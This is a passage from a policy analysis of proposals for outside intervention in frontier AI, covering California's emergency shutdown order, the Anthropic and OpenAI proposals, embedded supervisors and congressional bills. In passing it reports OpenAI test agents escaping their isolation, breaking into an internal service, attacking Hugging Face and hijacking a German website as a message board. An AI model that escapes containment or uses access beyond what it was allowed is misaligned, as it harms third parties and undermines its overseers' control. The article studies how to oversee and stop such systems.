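| California's emergency order | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Until the imminent danger passes | In court, after the order takes effect |
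| Anthropic's proposal to California | A judge, at the attorney general's request | A catastrophic risk that an independent check has confirmed | Temporarily | In court |
| OpenAI's proposal to California | The developer, under a legal duty | A threat from the system | Apparently for the developer to judge | No need |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Someone with that access could notice a strange result months before a release, or ask why the company was restarting a test.

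Amodei points to bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that bank supervisors have three advantages the evaluators would lack. The bank doesn't pay its supervisors directly, so it can't cut off one it dislikes. Supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows which comes next. They can also freeze a product or block a dividend, whereas an evaluator can only report.

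The researchers would turn the evaluators into supervisors as follows:

1. The developers pay into a common fund, and an independent body uses it to pay the supervisors.
2. A supervisor takes a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
3. A supervisor who is still not satisfied can stop any of three things: a training run above a published size, the release of a model above a published level of capability, or a decision to let agents work outside an isolated environment.

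The person who holds this power would not report to the chief executive. A contract could set it all up without a new law, and it would take effect only after a certain number of developers had signed, so that none had to go first. But a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work somewhere it didn't reach, as the researchers admit. The independent body doesn't exist yet either. The paper calls for rules on how much evidence a stop requires, without saying what they should be, and that is probably the hardest part to agree on. (Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which they disclose.)

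The paper also proposes a warning sign that doesn't depend on an incident. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and one independent team needs 120 days to check each. The team finishes checking the first model 120 days after it is ready, but the fifth 240 days after it is ready, when two newer models already exist.

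Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term *review debt* for doubts about one model that remain unresolved when work on the next begins. The two numbers alone would not stop anything. The developer would also say in advance which checks it must finish before its next big step and would have to wait until they were done, though a review that finished on time could still miss the danger.

### California's proposed shutdown order

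On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a state agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws within two months. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) names four to consider:

- placing *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that the state certifies to assess AI models, on site at every large developer
- having such an organisation check developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments
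- requiring a "kill switch" for the most capable models, which the organisation would keep testing
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control, as in that summer's attacks

Newsom's order for California agencies to develop new AI safety plans put no new duty on developers. In 2024, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm.

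The recommendations came out in November. Under them, the state would set the baseline standards, and independent testing would cover training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut their models down (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

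The emergency order would work like this, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* relays from the Anadolu news agency:

1. State officials obtain compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model.
2. They order the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and the order takes effect at once.
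3. The developer can challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
4. Officials lift the order when the imminent danger has passed.
5. The state's emergency-services office investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

CalMatters describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its own system. If the final law includes that condition, most orders would come after the company had rejected a warning.

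California might also gain the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, which Newsom's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Officials could apply a cap based on what a model can do, without waiting for an incident. But a cap that covered only work with no human input might apply too late to help, and a broader one would restrict work that developers already do every day. Anthropic said in September that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give officials something to measure.

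### A judge's order or a duty to switch off

In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both sent California proposals for stopping dangerous AI, but they disagree about who should make that decision. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares the proposals.

Anthropic proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, its use inside the company or its further development. An independent check would first have to confirm a risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic also proposed paying evaluators from a common, state-run fund, which is close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues want. Developers would report on risks at least every six months, including risks from internal models much more capable than the public ones.

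OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It objects to the phrase "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the danger, a developer might stop a training run, isolate one agent, take away its tools or suspend a whole service. Cloud providers and business customers would have duties for the parts they control. A developer can't always switch off a model whose weights it has published, because other people run their own copies.

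OpenAI's approach is quicker and can be much narrower, because a developer can isolate one agent without a hearing. But the developer still has to recognise the threat. OpenAI could have stopped its cybersecurity test on June 27, but its staff advised that it didn't need to. A legal duty might have made the staff more careful, but they would have had the same incomplete information.

Anthropic's approach takes the decision away from the company, but it is slower because the attorney general needs an independent finding and then has to go to a judge. It is better suited to a model that remains dangerous for months than to agents that are already breaking into a system.

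California could adopt both a tested shutdown procedure and orders from outside the company. The state's recommendations combine the two, but they let officials act before a judge has heard the case. Anthropic proposes mechanisms that could cut off an agent, a customer or an entire model, and OpenAI supports independent technical checks.

### Two cases from 2026 as a test

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June may have been unnecessary, and the Hugging Face attack in July was stopped too late. A good design should make both unnecessary and late interventions less likely.

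California's standard would probably have protected Fable, because the jailbreak, as Anthropic describes it, was hardly compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Officials could still have ordered the shutdown before defending it, but Anthropic could have gone to court under a law written for such orders. Anthropic's own proposal would have required the government to get an independent finding first. The company has an interest in that process, which would have spared it the June order.

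Faster reporting would have helped Hugging Face more than giving outside bodies a stronger power to stop developers. OpenAI's staff had found the break-in to an internal service by July 6. If the law had counted it as a critical incident, a 48-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on July 21, after the attack was over.

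A report would not have guaranteed action. OpenAI had repaired the service, and an official might well have decided that this was not yet a serious risk of losing control. It would have been much easier to justify asking OpenAI to keep the tests off until it could explain why its agents kept looking for a way out.

On a strict reading, none of the three powers listed for the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would have covered OpenAI's restart of a test on July 7. The restart was not a new training run, a release, or a decision to let agents out of their isolated environment. The list needs a fourth item to cover cases like this, such as the restart of any test whose isolation has failed. The time limits would also have to be short, because the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

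Early outside intervention depends on companies reporting what they know. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had reportedly known about the incident for weeks without announcing it.

### Congress and the White House

Members of Congress have proposed several ways for outside bodies to intervene earlier, but none had become law by late November 2026. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, the bipartisan proposals include independent audits, incident reporting, tests before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems.

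The most developed proposals are in the Great American AI Act, a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organisations. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that these auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, and not only whether it had followed its own framework. The draft didn't require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations, but one of Trahan's aides said a later version would. That would let auditors delay a dangerous model as well as give advice.

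The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which could have ruled out much of what California now proposes. The two members' later bill is the FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan published an updated version in November with a federal floor, meaning a national minimum, and a new category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. States can normally go beyond a floor, so this version seems to leave California much more room to make its own rules.

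Rival proposals include a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on another, though a deal looked distant in October (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, so overseers would not have to decide whether each such system was safe enough.

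A president who opposes binding rules can veto any of these. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract that many. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology policy, supports kill switches.

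President Donald Trump's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so no outsider can use it to force a company to stop. It could still be useful at Google, Meta and xAI, whose safety frameworks barely mention a board risk committee.

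When Amodei and Altman renewed their calls for tighter rules on November 30, they cited voluntary pauses. Those pauses are good evidence that a developer can survive stopping, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a stop it disagreed with.

### Needless stops and political misuse

Any power to act early will sometimes stop a model that was safe, as Rosenbacke and colleagues accept. Raising the threshold for intervention would disrupt less harmless work but let more danger through. Even if the rule is written in advance, people will still argue about how to define and measure the trigger.

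A short halt costs less if it proves unnecessary. In the earlier worked example, a $100 million halt was worth its cost once the chance of an unsafe release passed 2%. If a halt of a few days cost $10 million and still averted half the damage, the threshold would be 0.2%. But the overseer must learn something during the halt, or it will face the same decision afterward with no new information.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation worry about political misuse, because officials have already intervened without set rules. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised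 licensing regime".

Supporters of a statute can fairly reply that officials will put political pressure on companies even without one, as they did over Mythos and GPT-5.6, and that a law would at least make them state their evidence to a judge. But a law can't guarantee that the person applying it has no personal stake. Newsom, for instance, is widely expected to run for president, and a dramatic shutdown would bring him publicity.

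On this point, Anthropic's proposal is safer than California's, because a judge hears the case before the model is shut down. One compromise would let officials act at once but have their order lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it. That would preserve most of the speed, and an official with weak evidence would soon have to defend it to a judge.

### Small competitors and China

Audits and secure testing have fixed costs that the largest developers can most easily afford, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for regulation. Newsom's order limits the on-site requirement to large developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest rules that grow with a model's capability and shared services for smaller companies. They concede that this would reduce smaller companies' disadvantage without eliminating it, and say that the developers under review must not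 write the rules.

Developers that publish their weights couldn't carry out a shutdown order on copies that other people run, so an outside body would have to intervene before publication. A strict law might therefore rule out open publication of the most capable models, which would help companies that keep theirs closed.

Trump's main objection is that regulation would help China. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in September. In July, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that the best new Chinese model was still behind the leading American models, as its developer admitted. The article predicted that Chinese models would reach a dangerous level within about six months, and that Beijing would then have similar reasons to restrict them.

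If that forecast is right, the American lead over China is less than a year, since Anthropic had a Mythos model in April. A week's emergency stop would use up little of that lead, while holding back every new model for a three-month review would use up much of it, so the objection applies more to slow routine approval than to rare emergency orders. Some stops might protect the lead. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, and suggests that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models.

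### Supervisors who depend on the company

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers so that they will be invited back.

California's panel would license auditors and revoke the licences of those that weren't independent enough. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one. Developers would apparently still pay the auditors' fees. A common fund would address how auditors are paid but not necessarily how they are chosen, so it would fit well with having the state assign them.

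Neither would remove the dependence completely. Supervisors would still rely on the developer's staff to explain what they were looking at, and many people qualified for the job have worked for a developer or may want to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms for supervisors, a waiting period before they can join the company, and a public record of everything the company refuses to show. They expect these measures to make the dependence smaller and easier to see.

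Employees are another source of early warnings, but they take bigger risks. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. One of them, giving one side of the dispute, said, "I believe we were fired for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. The California panel wants whistleblower protection to cover contractors and former employees, which would help people who have already lost their jobs.

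### What has been tried

Other industries have tried most elements of early outside intervention, though not on anything that changes as fast as AI. Bank supervisors have long had the power to halt activities, with mixed results. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found and could expel them. This is the best precedent for a contract among AI developers because the industry created it. Expulsion would hurt an AI developer much less than it hurt a bank, unless investors, cloud providers or customers refused to deal with a company that had left.

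The closest thing to an emergency order on AI has been the Commerce Department's action in June, which had no statutory process behind it. It was also an unplanned test of a shutdown, which Anthropic completed within hours. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the test itself five days before it stopped all use of the research model. Florida has asked a court to order a halt, but no ruling is known. No developer is known to have signed a contract giving an outsider the power to stop its work.

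Licensed verifiers have not yet started work. California has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for them, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Some forecasters think AI could train a more powerful successor on its own as early as summer 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider it defeatist and premature to give up on policy for that reason. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on reporting and shutdown powers, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Developers could sign a contract with a supervisor at any time, without waiting for Becerra or the legislature.
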